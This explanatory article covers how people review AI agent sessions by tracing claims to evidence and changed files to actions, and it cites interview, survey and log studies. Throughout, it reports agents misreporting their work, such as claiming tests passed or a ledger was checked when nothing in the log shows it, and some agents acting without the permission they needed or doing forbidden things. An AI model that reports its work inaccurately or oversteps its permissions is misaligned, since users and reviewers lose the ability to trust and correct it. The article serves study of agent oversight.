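# How people review AI agent sessions: tracing claims to evidence and changed files to actions

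## What a reviewer of an agent session has to work with

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using other software. The model takes an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it stops and writes a message to the user. An agent session is one continuous run, from the user's request to the agent's last message. Some sessions take a minute, while others take hours and contain hundreds of commands. The user has rarely watched the work happen but still has to accept the result, reject it or send it back.

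A reviewer can look at the trace, the artefacts and the self-report. The trace is the time-ordered record of the session's messages, tool calls and file changes. A tool call is one action the agent takes through software, such as loading a web page, together with its result. An artefact is anything the session made or changed that a person can open afterwards, such as a code file, a table or a plot. The self-report is the agent's closing message about what it did and found. A claim is any statement in the agent's output that a reviewer may need to check. The self-report is usually much shorter than the trace or the artefacts. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), it also often becomes the main account of the work, because developers seldom follow each action and an agent that picks the work up later relies on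 records of the earlier steps.

### Why the end result is not enough

A reviewer can ignore the agent's closing message and check the actual state of the system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". The outcome in that example is whether a reservation exists in the database, so a reviewer who looks there will catch an agent that announced a booking but made none.

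A reviewer can't tell from the database how the agent got the booking, though, and the agent may have done something wrong along the way. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that pursue long cases on behalf of patients, agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs. In 254 of those 921, they broke at least one procedural rule: 164 runs went ahead without a permission they needed, 126 included an action or message that no evidence backed, and 88 did something the rules forbade (some runs had more than one of these faults). Claude Opus 5, the model that finished the most cases, broke a rule in 36% of the cases it finished, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The share of completed runs that broke a rule rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest. This is a problem because hard cases are where a reviewer would most like to look only at the result. *Beyond Task Completion*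 (2026) calls this pattern "corrupt success" and puts it at about 27% of the successes of GPT-5, an older model.

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 agent self-reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each with the tool records that preceded it. In 162 reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They did not count the absence of a test, by itself, against a report. Such claims can look reasonable. In one case, a user had errors about missing database tables, and the agent added calls to create the tables and said they would now exist in time. The agent had made the edit, but the routine it called discarded every piece of SQL, the database's command language, because each piece began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, and the agent discovered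 the cause only after the user complained.

A reviewer who opened the changed file in that case would have seen a fix that looked sensible. Yang and colleagues point out that the quality of an agent's work is separate from the accuracy of its report, since an agent can describe an unfinished task accurately or a finished one inaccurately.

### An invented session of seven steps

In this short, invented session, a shop gives an agent its sales file and asks how much the shop refunded last quarter.

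1. The agent reads sales.csv.
2. It writes a script, clean.py, to tidy the data.
3. It runs clean.py, which makes clean.csv.
4. It computes totals.csv from clean.csv.
5. It finds duplicate rows in clean.csv and patches clean.py to remove them.
6. It reruns clean.py, which replaces clean.csv.
7. It reports a refund total from totals.csv, "checked against the ledger".

If the shop's manager opens only the files, everything looks right. The script removes duplicates, clean.csv has none, and totals.csv is a tidy table that includes the reported number. The manager could catch the problem by adding up clean.csv again and comparing the results, but that means redoing step 4, and few people redo work that looks finished. No file in the folder gives evidence either way about the ledger.

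Claim-first review starts from a claim and traces it back to its evidence. The agent's last message claims a refund total and a check against a ledger. The total comes from totals.csv, which the agent made in step 4 from clean.csv as it stood after step 3, when it still contained duplicates. The agent later fixed the duplicates but never recomputed the totals, so the refund total is based on the uncorrected file. To verify the check, the reviewer searches the trace for a tool call that opened a ledger and finds none.

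The reviewer does not yet know whether the total is wrong. It is still correct if none of the duplicate rows was a refund. Yang and colleagues likewise treat missing support for a claim as less than proof that the claim is false. The reviewer can resolve this by running step 4 again. The ledger claim is a more serious problem because it describes an action that, if the trace is complete, did not occur.

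In artefact-first review, the reviewer starts from a file, traces it back to the action that produced it, and then looks forward for anything that used or checked it. The current version of clean.csv, for example, was made from sales.csv by the patched script in step 6. The only later step, step 7, used totals.csv instead of the corrected file, so the correction made no difference to the answer the manager received. No step checked that the patch had removed all the duplicates, either.

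Both routes expose the stale total here because the session is so short, but neither can replace the other. An artefact-first reviewer would have no reason to examine the ledger claim, because the check never happened and so left no file to start from. If the agent had also deleted some rows from sales.csv in step 5 without reporting it, a claim-first reviewer would have had no claim to trace to the deletion.

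Neither fault is unusual. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, contains six unsupported reports on newly built agents. In four of them, the coding agent vouched for code, or a path through it, that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program wrote the required outputs for both development cases, although the delivered file differed from every version it had run. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts an agent's statement that it verified its code as supported only if a relevant check ran after the last change to the source. Without such a check, the statement is unsupported even if the patch passes the official tests. An AI assistant judged that 22 and 32 of 510 runs failed this rule in the study's two set-ups.

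*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) includes a case similar to the missing ledger check. An agent wrote in its research report that, as a robustness check, it had catalogued 30 statements from one historical text and 14 from another. The code it ran contained no such catalogue and no source for either count. A model graded the report without comparing it with the code and gave it full marks on every dimension.

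### What a log leaves out

The numbered list above is in effect a log. It is accurate and contains all the facts that the two reviews found, but it doesn't show how the steps are connected. Step 7 comes directly after step 6, so someone reading quickly will assume that the total came from the corrected file. The name clean.csv appears in both step 4 and step 6, and nothing shows that the file's contents changed in between.

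*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people record agent runs, notes that logs keep events in sequence but often leave implicit which event influenced or supported which. A provenance graph makes these connections explicit, as a network of actions and artefacts whose links show what used, produced, checked or supported what. The survey deliberately leaves time order out of its list of relations, because the order of two steps is not evidence that the later one depended on the earlier one.

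The standard vocabulary for such graphs is older than AI agents. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the consortium that sets standards for the web, has three basic terms. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities, such as a run of a script. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so both the manager and the AI agent would qualify. One provision matters a good deal for review: a single artefact may correspond to several entities. W3C's example is a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, where "car in Boston" goes into the activity and "car in Cambridge" comes out. In the same way clean.csv is one file name and two entities. With the versions separated, the invented session looks like this:

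| Step | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the data | sales.csv | nothing |
| 2. Write the script | nothing on record | clean.py, version 1 |
| 3. Run the script | sales.csv; clean.py, version 1 | clean.csv, version 1 |
| 4. Compute totals | clean.csv, version 1 | totals.csv |
| 5. Patch the script | clean.csv, version 1; clean.py, version 1 | clean.py, version 2 |
| 6. Rerun the script | sales.csv; clean.py, version 2 | clean.csv, version 2 |
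| 7. Report | totals.csv | the self-report |

A reviewer working artefact-first finds that version 2 of clean.csv appears only in the right-hand column. One working claim-first reads leftwards from the self-report through totals.csv and reaches version 1. No ledger appears anywhere.

A patient person can draw this table by hand from a log of seven steps. With several hundred steps, drawing it becomes the main work of the review. That is why *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds typed links between claims and evidence for the reviewer, and why a system called AgentTrails applies rules to a log to identify which action used which output.

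How far a reviewer should trust a link in the graph depends on how it got there. The software records captured links as the session runs, for example when step 4 opens clean.csv. A rule or a model works out inferred links afterwards. If the log holds only a command that ran a script, the fact that the script read clean.csv has to be inferred from its text, and the inference may be wrong. Wang and colleagues add a third kind, links that the agent itself declares, and rank them as the weakest. The ledger check in the invented session exists only as a declared link. A graph that drew it with the same kind of arrow as the captured links would mislead the reviewer more than the bare log does.

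### Influence and support

Even a captured link doesn't prove that one thing was derived from another. W3C warns that an activity can use one thing and generate another without the second deriving from the first, as when a painter mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. If the agent had opened the ledger just before step 7 and disregarded it, the software would have captured a genuine link between the ledger and the report even though the agent never made the check.

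Wang and colleagues separate influence from support because a tool result can shape a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can set off an action while supporting nothing. A reviewer tests for influence by asking whether the step would have come out differently without the input, which may take a rerun to settle. Testing for support requires someone to compare the claim with the file's contents and judge whether they justify it.

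In the invented session, the agent took the reported total from totals.csv, so that file influenced the total about as strongly as a source can. The file does not support the total, though, because it is based on rows that the agent later found to contain duplicates. A source can also support a claim without having influenced it. The shop's ledger, which the agent never opened, would do so if it happened to show the same refund total, but "checked against the ledger" would still be false.

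Yang and colleagues offer a workable standard, under which evidence supports a claim only if it matches the claim's object, conditions and state. The file totals.csv matches the object, refunds, but not the state, because it reflects the data before the correction. A test that covered three input files would not match the conditions of a claim that covered twelve.

Wang and colleagues define nine relations, of which only support and contradiction have no counterpart in PROV, because PROV records how things came about and these two compare what things contain. Software can log that step 4 used a file, but not that the file justified the conclusion. An arrow marked "supports" in a display therefore reflects a judgement by a person or a model, which a reviewer may want to make again.

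### The auditor's two directions

Financial auditors face much the same problem with a company's books, and their standards state that the direction of a check determines which errors it can find. The *Financial Audit Manual* from GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, gives a separate procedure for each direction. To test whether recorded expenses really occurred, the auditor picks entries from the general ledger, the master record of the accounts, and examines the invoice behind each to find any that lack one. To test whether the books leave anything out, the auditor starts from an independent source, such as a log of shipments, and checks that each shipment appears in the recorded revenue.

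GAO calls it inappropriate to run the first test backwards, by picking invoices and tracing them to the ledger. A made-up expense has no invoice, so no sample of invoices can reveal it. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard from the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, the relevance of evidence likewise depends on whether the test is for overstatement or understatement.

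An agent's claims correspond to the entries in a ledger. Claim-first review is like checking ledger entries against invoices, and it finds claims that have no evidence, such as the claimed check that never took place. The forward half of artefact-first review is like checking shipments against the ledger, and it finds work that never reached the result or changes that the agent did not mention. GAO's condition for this direction also applies, so the reviewer should select items from a source likely to contain everything that should be on record. The agent's own list of changed files is a poor source. A comparison of the folder before and after the session is better, and so is a trace if it has no gaps and the agent does not write it.

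Asking the agent does not replace checking the trace. The PCAOB does not accept inquiry of a company's staff, by itself, as sufficient evidence for a relevant assertion. Similarly, an agent's answer to "did you really check the ledger?" is another claim to check against the trace. Asking can still be useful, as in the database case, where the agent found its own error after the user challenged it.

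Under double-entry bookkeeping, a misstatement in one account affects at least one other, so GAO sometimes lets auditors test some accounts only for existence and others only for completeness, and rely on the connection between accounts to expose other misstatements. An agent's claims and its file changes are not connected like this. An agent can delete a file and omit the deletion from its self-report, and every sentence in the report can still be true. For a first audit, when auditors know little about how the accounts interact, GAO generally wants them to test directly for both existence and completeness. Someone opening the trace of a session they did not watch is in much the same position.

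## How seventeen developers check their agents' work

Developers who use coding agents mostly have to work out their own checking procedure, whereas auditors have a manual that specifies in which direction to check. In one-hour video interviews in July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, all at Microsoft, asked 17 of these developers what they do. Their paper, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), appeared at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

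The researchers looked for participants among their professional contacts and asked those people for further names. They then used a short questionnaire to limit the group to people who used agents for work at least weekly and called themselves at least somewhat experienced with them. Twelve of the 17 used agents every day, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more.

Twelve of the seventeen developers worked at the researchers' own company. The researchers had not intended this, but confidentiality agreements and commercial rivalry made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part, while colleagues felt freer to talk. The twelve came from separate teams with no shared projects, and the five from other companies described similar experiences.

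### Before and during the run

Dhanorkar and colleagues sort what they heard into four forms of oversight: control set up beforehand, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards. They acknowledge that this division partly reflects their questions, which covered the time before, during and after a run.

Developers can control an agent in advance through settings and standing instructions. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another developer thought the most important asset was the instruction file that explains the codebase to the agent. Others kept the default settings.

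In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft and revise a plan before the agent writes any code. The developer also splits the job into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes writes a few crucial lines by hand to show the agent which solution to follow.

Participants rarely monitored the agent in real time. Most never looked at its reasoning while it worked, and the others only glanced at it. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small. On production software, participants usually gave the agent jobs that took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. An indirect sign, such as an unusually long run, was typically what prompted them to check. One developer had found that an agent seldom got back on track after a correction, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

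### What they open and what they skip

Participants talked most about reviewing work after the agent finished. This review often starts with the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. One developer goes through it file by file, as he would with a colleague's code. He gets an overall impression, then looks at the main areas the agent changed, and leaves smaller things until last. Another looks at every method signature (the line that gives a function's name and inputs) and questions any that seem unnecessary. Others go to the test results, the plan or the agent's summary of its changes. For large changes, one engineering manager has the agent draw a diagram of how data flows through the code, to check whether the main components are present and properly connected.

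The developers skip the trace more than anything else. One was glad to have the agent's reasoning on record but did not read it through, because only the end result mattered to him. Some also avoid reading code line by line, depending on the job. A developer whose code becomes part of a larger system reads and approves every line, since colleagues rely on him to know how it works. Another, who builds prototypes for demonstrations, is happy to let the agent "run wild".

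The developers begin an artefact-first review but stop early. They start from the changed code and judge it as it stands, seldom going back to the action that produced it. When a test fails, they use the failure to find which part of the code to examine, then prompt the agent again. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same from interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One of them did not go through much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". A reviewer who follows that rule would not check the trace of a session that appears to have worked.

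Full review is also slow. One developer needed quite some time just to change a font size, because she had not written the code and had to understand it first. An agent may alter other things while fixing one problem, so a careful reviewer has to reread the whole change after every attempt.

### Four shortcuts

Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four heuristics, or rules of thumb, that developers use in place of full review.

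One heuristic is to treat the agent's plan as an accurate picture of its work. A plan takes much less time to check than the code, but a developer who checks only the plan will miss any departure from it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, looked for such departures in 21,120 runs by four models on bug-fixing tasks, under eight settings that varied or removed the plan. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 often left out steps or changed their order, GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and Devstral-small kept to the order but added steps of its own. These are older or smaller models, and they were following a general plan from the tool's standing instructions, so an agent today may well keep closer to a plan that it drafted with a developer. The heuristic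 can fail even when the agent follows its plan. In the invented session, a plan to clean the data, compute the totals and report them would have matched the trace, but the refund total would still have come from the uncorrected file.

Another heuristic is that code is correct if it passes its tests. Test results are quicker to read than code, and a developer can rerun the tests after every attempt. One participant argued that, with complete tests, nobody would need to open the source code. But complete tests are hard to get, and tests miss any fault in behaviour they don't cover. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that maintainers would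 reject roughly half of the changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, while others failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Unlike in ordinary use, the agents had no chance to revise their work. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports a similar problem with a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. Even when the agent had run the right test files and they had passed, 28% of patches failed a benchmark's hidden tests.

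Dissanayake and colleagues created this situation in a laboratory. They had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the supplied checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Across all tasks, participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects.

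A passing test also goes out of date, as the shop's refund total did, if the agent edits the code afterwards.

Developers also skim the agent's output, explanations and summaries, assuming that a serious problem will look wrong. Skimming makes a large change manageable, but it misses faults that look right, such as the database fix whose SQL never ran. Someone skimming a summary also can't notice what it leaves out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that a self-report refers to only about one action in eleven. The data-flow diagram has a related weakness, because the agent that draws it may also have written the code.

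Finally, developers tend to trust the agent when they don't know the subject. They can then use a new library or language without learning it first, but they miss mistakes that an expert would notice. One participant shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and said the code "looked legit", but reading is of limited use to someone who can't yet tell good code from bad. In the laboratory study, self-rated beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

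The engineering manager who asks for diagrams also gives the same prompt to two agents and feels more confident if they agree. This should catch an occasional mistake by one agent, but not one that both make because the prompt was ambiguous.

### Attention over the course of a task

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers work rather than relying only on their accounts. The engineers worked at a large software company in the Philippines and had between less than a year and more than ten years of experience. Each gave the coding agent Cline the same ready-made request for a script that would find an Excel file with a "dashboard" sheet, copy some values and create a second workbook.

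All four engineers were attentive at the start, and three read the conversation and the plan carefully. While Cline wrote and ran the code, two of them looked around the room. A third engineer, on seeing the output, refused to read "all of that", a remark that became the paper's title. At the end, the engineers checked the Excel file but paid little attention to the script. Only the engineer who had refused to read the output investigated further, after noticing inconsistencies in the result.

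Immediately afterwards, with the code out of sight, three of the four could name the first file created and two could name the folder. None knew how many functions the script had. The researchers asked the four why they had made no further changes. One answered "It worked" and another "I trust Cline".

An engineer can forget how many functions a script has and still have checked it properly, and Catalan and colleagues planted no faults for the engineers to find. Attention might also have fallen among engineers working without an agent, but the study had no such comparison group. Still, the pattern fits the interviews, in which developers said they put effort into planning to save effort on review. This is risky if the agent departs from the plan, because by then the developer is paying less attention.

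### Efficient rather than perfect

Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. At first, one researcher saw the developers' heuristics as risky shortcuts, while another saw them as ways of coping. The two went back to the interviews to see why participants used the heuristics, and concluded that they are imperfect but necessary because agents produce too much, too quickly, for anyone to follow all of it.

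In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 69% said that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate. Full review is not always reliable either. When METR showed the maintainers in its study 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, they approved only about 68%. It also makes sense to spend less time on review where mistakes do little harm. A bug in a prototype may do none, and a developer who uses version control, which stores earlier versions of the code, can undo a bad change.

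The argument from low stakes works only if people check more when the stakes are high. Wu and colleagues found signs of the opposite. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of agent action in the survey without close review more often than the other respondents did. The argument from reversibility doesn't cover every action either. Version control can restore a source file, but it can't bring back a deleted customer database or recall a password the agent has sent elsewhere, and these events may not appear in a diff. Of the respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

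People also get little warning that a shortcut has failed. In the laboratory study, participants who left a hidden defect unfixed rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the actual drop may be smaller.

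These objections apply more to indiscriminate shortcuts than to saving time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that 40 of the 71 attempts checked a risk specific to the task, and 26 of these ended in a fix. Another 23 used only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example, and hardly any succeeded. Attempts that found a defect took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for those that missed it. A reviewer with ten minutes would probably do better to test for the most harmful mistake the agent could have made than to skim everything.

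### How far the samples reach

Seventeen interviews are enough to show that a practice exists and why people adopt it, but not how common it is, especially since participants came through personal contacts and most shared an employer. Dhanorkar and colleagues also note that their participants had generous computing budgets, so cost hardly affected how they worked. The researchers relied on what developers said about their reviews and did not measure how many errors the developers missed. The four engineers in the Philippines were observed directly, but only on one small task.

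The survey by Wu and colleagues, from August and September 2026, gives a rough idea of how common these practices are, although it also relies on self-reports and volunteers. In the survey, 56% of respondents said they inspected diffs, 38% relied on automated tests, and only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. This supports the impression that developers look at code much more than at traces. But 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, which the interviewees rarely did. Longer tasks or the different mix of people could explain this difference.

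Checking habits also vary between professions. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) looked at scientists and other researchers who program. Of their accounts of checking AI-written code, 22.5% mentioned running it and inspecting the output, 19.4% mentioned reading it, and 2.8% mentioned a test suite. Because so few mentioned tests, overconfidence in passing tests is unlikely to be their main problem.

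## What agents' final reports leave out: 5,851 coding sessions

Developers often read an agent's summary and skip its trace, so it matters how much of the work the summary covers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich of Texas Tech University compared the closing messages of real coding sessions with logs of what the agents did, and found that the messages covered about one action in eleven. They also tested whether reports drift towards describing the agent's original plan when the agent did something else. Both results depend partly on how the researchers defined their measures.

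### The sessions

The sessions come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection that researchers at Stanford University maintain. The researchers collect the sessions from public code repositories whose developers have installed a logging tool from the company Entire and agreed to publish the logs. The tool saves the developer's prompts, the agent's messages and the tool calls, and links each session to the resulting code changes.

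Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an early release of the collection, with 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories and 355,942 tool calls. Anthropic's Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the sessions, OpenCode for 10.6% and OpenAI's Codex for 3.6%. By September 2026 the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories.

These developers are early adopters who work in public, so the collection has no private company code. It probably also has too few failures, because the tool never publishes a session's log if the developer throws away everything the agent produced. About 16% of the sessions in the larger release come from Entire's own repository.

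### Three records and six types of action

The study compares each session's plan, log of tool calls and self-report. The plan is what the agent said it would do, in its messages or in a task list. The agent doesn't write the log, so the log can be used to check the other two.

To compare sentences with tool calls, the researchers reduce all three records to sequences of six action types:

- READ: open or search files
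- WRITE: create or edit files
- EXECUTE: run commands, tests or builds
- NETWORK: fetch something from elsewhere
- ORCHESTRATE: manage a task list or hand work to another agent
- OTHER

A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picks out the planned steps and the claims. A program then assigns each a type by looking for certain words. It classifies tool calls by tool name and command.

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Across all reports, 62.7% of claims described something the agent did, 32.0% described an outcome, such as a bug that no longer occurs, and 5.3% described something the agent left alone. The model found a plan in only 2,646 of the sessions that had a log, and 2,327 sessions had all three records.

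### Omission and recoverability

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

If a claim names a file or a command, a rule matches it to the first log entry that contains the name. A language model matches most of the other claims to log entries. In the invented session about the shop's refunds, the agent took six actions before its report. The claim about the refund total matches the step that made totals.csv, and the claim about checking the ledger matches nothing. Only one of the six actions is matched, so omission is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

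Across 5,115 real sessions, mean omission was 0.906 and the median was 0.949. The mean report therefore referred to 9.4% of the actions.

Recoverability is a test of what a reader could work out from the report alone. Haiku received only the report and listed the types of action it implied, with instructions not to add actions that merely seemed likely. The researchers then compared how often each type appeared in the list and in the log:

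F1 = 2 × correctly listed actions ÷ (listed actions + logged actions)

The mean F1 over 5,289 sessions was 0.202, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich overstate this result when they describe it as recovering about a fifth of the log. A report with seven items, all correct, scores 0.21 against a log of 59 actions but covers only 12% of the log. The score also doesn't account for which files the agent read or changed.

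A high omission score is almost unavoidable. Each claim can match at most one action, so a report that makes four claims about a session with 59 actions must omit at least 55 of them, or 93%. If one of the four claims matches nothing, omission rises to 94.9%, which is the study's median. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. But the one-match limit also makes reports look less complete than they are. An agent that writes "updated all twelve handlers" gets credit for one edit, even if the log contains all twelve.

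Recoverability has a similar ceiling. If Haiku correctly lists one action for each of four claims, its F1 against a log of 59 actions is only 0.13.

The comparison is also between one message and a whole session. A session in SWE-chat can contain several requests, and agents wrote 41,622 responses across the 5,851 sessions, or about seven per session. Some of these are running commentary, but others report on finished work. A developer who asked for three fixes in turn may have read about the first two before the last message arrived. The 9.4% figure is a fair measure for someone who reads only the closing message, but it underestimates what a developer who followed the conversation would know.

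The omission score also doesn't distinguish between actions a reviewer can safely ignore and ones that matter. Failing to report a deleted folder could be serious, but it adds no more to the score than failing to report a file read, and a report is easier to use when it leaves out thirty file reads. The log has 1,148 commands of kinds that are hard to undo, such as recursive deletions and forced pushes, which overwrite a project's shared history. A separate omission rate for these would be more useful to a reviewer than the overall figure. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) takes this narrower approach in a test of coding agents. It counts runs in which the agent executes a destructive command and never mentions it.

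Despite these limits, the study gives reviewers a reason not to treat a report that omits a lot as a sign that the session went badly. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, after adjusting for session length and the numbers of actions and claims.

### Divergence and repair

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of actions that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed:

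divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ number of planned steps

It is 0 if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, and 1 if none does. Repair measures whether the report resembles the plan more than the log:

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ number of claims

It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the report is closer to the plan.

Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it, edits it again and stops. The plan is READ, WRITE, EXECUTE and the log is READ, WRITE, WRITE. They share two actions in order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. Repair depends on what the agent then reports:

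| Report | Sequence | Match with plan | Match with log | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Read the settings, edited them and ran the tests" | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE | 3/3 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| "Read the settings and edited them" | READ, WRITE | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0 |
| "Read the settings, edited them, then edited them again" | READ, WRITE, WRITE | 2/3 | 3/3 | −1/3 |

A true report can get the same score as the first report, which is false. Suppose the agent had run the tests first, to see them fail, and then read and edited the file. The log would be EXECUTE, READ, WRITE. Every claim in the first report would be true, but repair would still be +1/3, because the report lists the actions in the planned order. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly caution that their result concerns the sequence a report implies and doesn't show intent or a false outcome.

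Mean divergence from the plan was 0.357, and on average agents did not carry out 27.7% of their planned steps. Departing from the plan didn't predict whether the developer would later modify the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). This is reasonable, since an agent should change its plan when it learns something from the code.

Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. Median repair was zero, and repair was positive in 38.7% of sessions. But repair rose with divergence. A regression estimated it to be 0.771 higher at a divergence of 1 than at 0 (95% interval 0.648 to 0.895). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that a report matches the work when the agent follows its plan, and shifts back towards the plan when the agent abandons it.

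The first half of that conclusion follows from the formulas. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order. The log must then also contain any sequence that the report shares with the plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. Repair therefore has to be zero or negative, whatever the agent wrote.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling at every other level of divergence. A planned step that is missing from the log can add at most one item to the report's match with the plan that the report's match with the log lacks. So:

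repair ≤ divergence × (number of planned steps ÷ number of claims)

Some of the upward slope would be likely even if reports had no tendency to drift towards plans, because the maximum possible repair rises with divergence. With the median six planned steps and four claims, repair can't exceed 0.15 when divergence is 0.1, but it can reach 0.5 when divergence is 1/3. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of all three records and found that 95% of the slope remained, but this adjustment doesn't remove the limit that divergence itself places on repair. A better test would pair each plan and log with a report from another session and measure how much of the slope remains.

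How the program assigns types could also add to the slope. It labels the plan and the report by their words but the log by tool and command. In one of the study's published examples, text searches from the command line count as EXECUTE. If an agent planned "search the test files" and reported "searched the test files", the program would probably label both as READ. With no other steps, divergence and repair would both be 1, the maximum, even though the agent followed its plan and reported it correctly.

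The formulas don't explain everything, because they allow positive repair at high divergence but don't require it. A report could still follow the log. In the sessions with the highest divergence, the whole distribution of repair was higher, so the reports resembled the plans more, at least as the program labelled them. That gives a reviewer some reason to compare the plan with the log, especially if the report reads like a list of the planned steps. But it is weak evidence that agents tend to rewrite their work to fit their plans.

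### "All tests pass"

None of these measures shows whether a particular claim is true. The researchers did check a set of claims against the logs by hand, and those cases are more useful to a reviewer than the averages.

In one session the agent reported "All tests pass." The log had twelve actions, all READ or EXECUTE, and every EXECUTE action was a text search through the test files. The agent never ran the tests. Another agent said it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained only file reads, three edits and commands that display the state of the local copy. A third claimed to have created pull request 117 (a pull request is a proposal to merge code into a project). It had inspected an automated test run and read some files, but no command in the log created a pull request.

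Other claims matched the logs. One agent said it had posted a review comment on a pull request, and the log contained the command that posted it.

The claims about the push, the pull request and the comment are action claims. Each describes something the agent did, so a reviewer can look for the tool call that did it, as with the shop's ledger check. "All tests pass" is an outcome claim, because it describes the state of the code. An edit may make the tests pass, but only a test run can show that they do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore recommend linking an outcome claim to the action that verified it, and marking the claim if the log has no such action.

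A program can do part of this check. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* also counts runs in which the agent claims that tests pass without having run any. The method needs only the final message and the command log. It uses counts and fixed lists of phrases, so no model has to judge the claim.

Even when a reviewer finds an action that verified something, it may not cover the agent's claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that repaired a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried again, the real program still hung. A link from the claim to the test would have led a reviewer to a test that was actually run, but not with the real program.

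Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line about 236 checked files and reported "All clean." The line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. A third agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy." The health check result was real, but it came from the previous version.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, while 13.3% misdescribed a recorded action, number or check result. The sample leaves out errors that users didn't notice. It may exaggerate the share of overstated success, because a feature that still fails is easier to spot than a wrong count.

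### The model judge was too lenient

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were unsupported. The language model that matched claims to actions labeled 35.3% of the claims as unsupported. To check 99 of the model's labels, a human coder looked at each claim and its log, without seeing the label, and decided whether any action supported the claim.

The model had found 66 of the 99 claims supported, and the human found 36. They agreed that 29 were supported and 26 were not. The model approved 37 claims that the human rejected, and the reverse happened seven times.

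They therefore agreed on 56% of the claims. They would have agreed on about 45% by chance, given how often each answered "supported". Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, was 0.185. The researchers treat this as a failed validation and conclude nothing from the 35.3% except that the true figure is probably higher.

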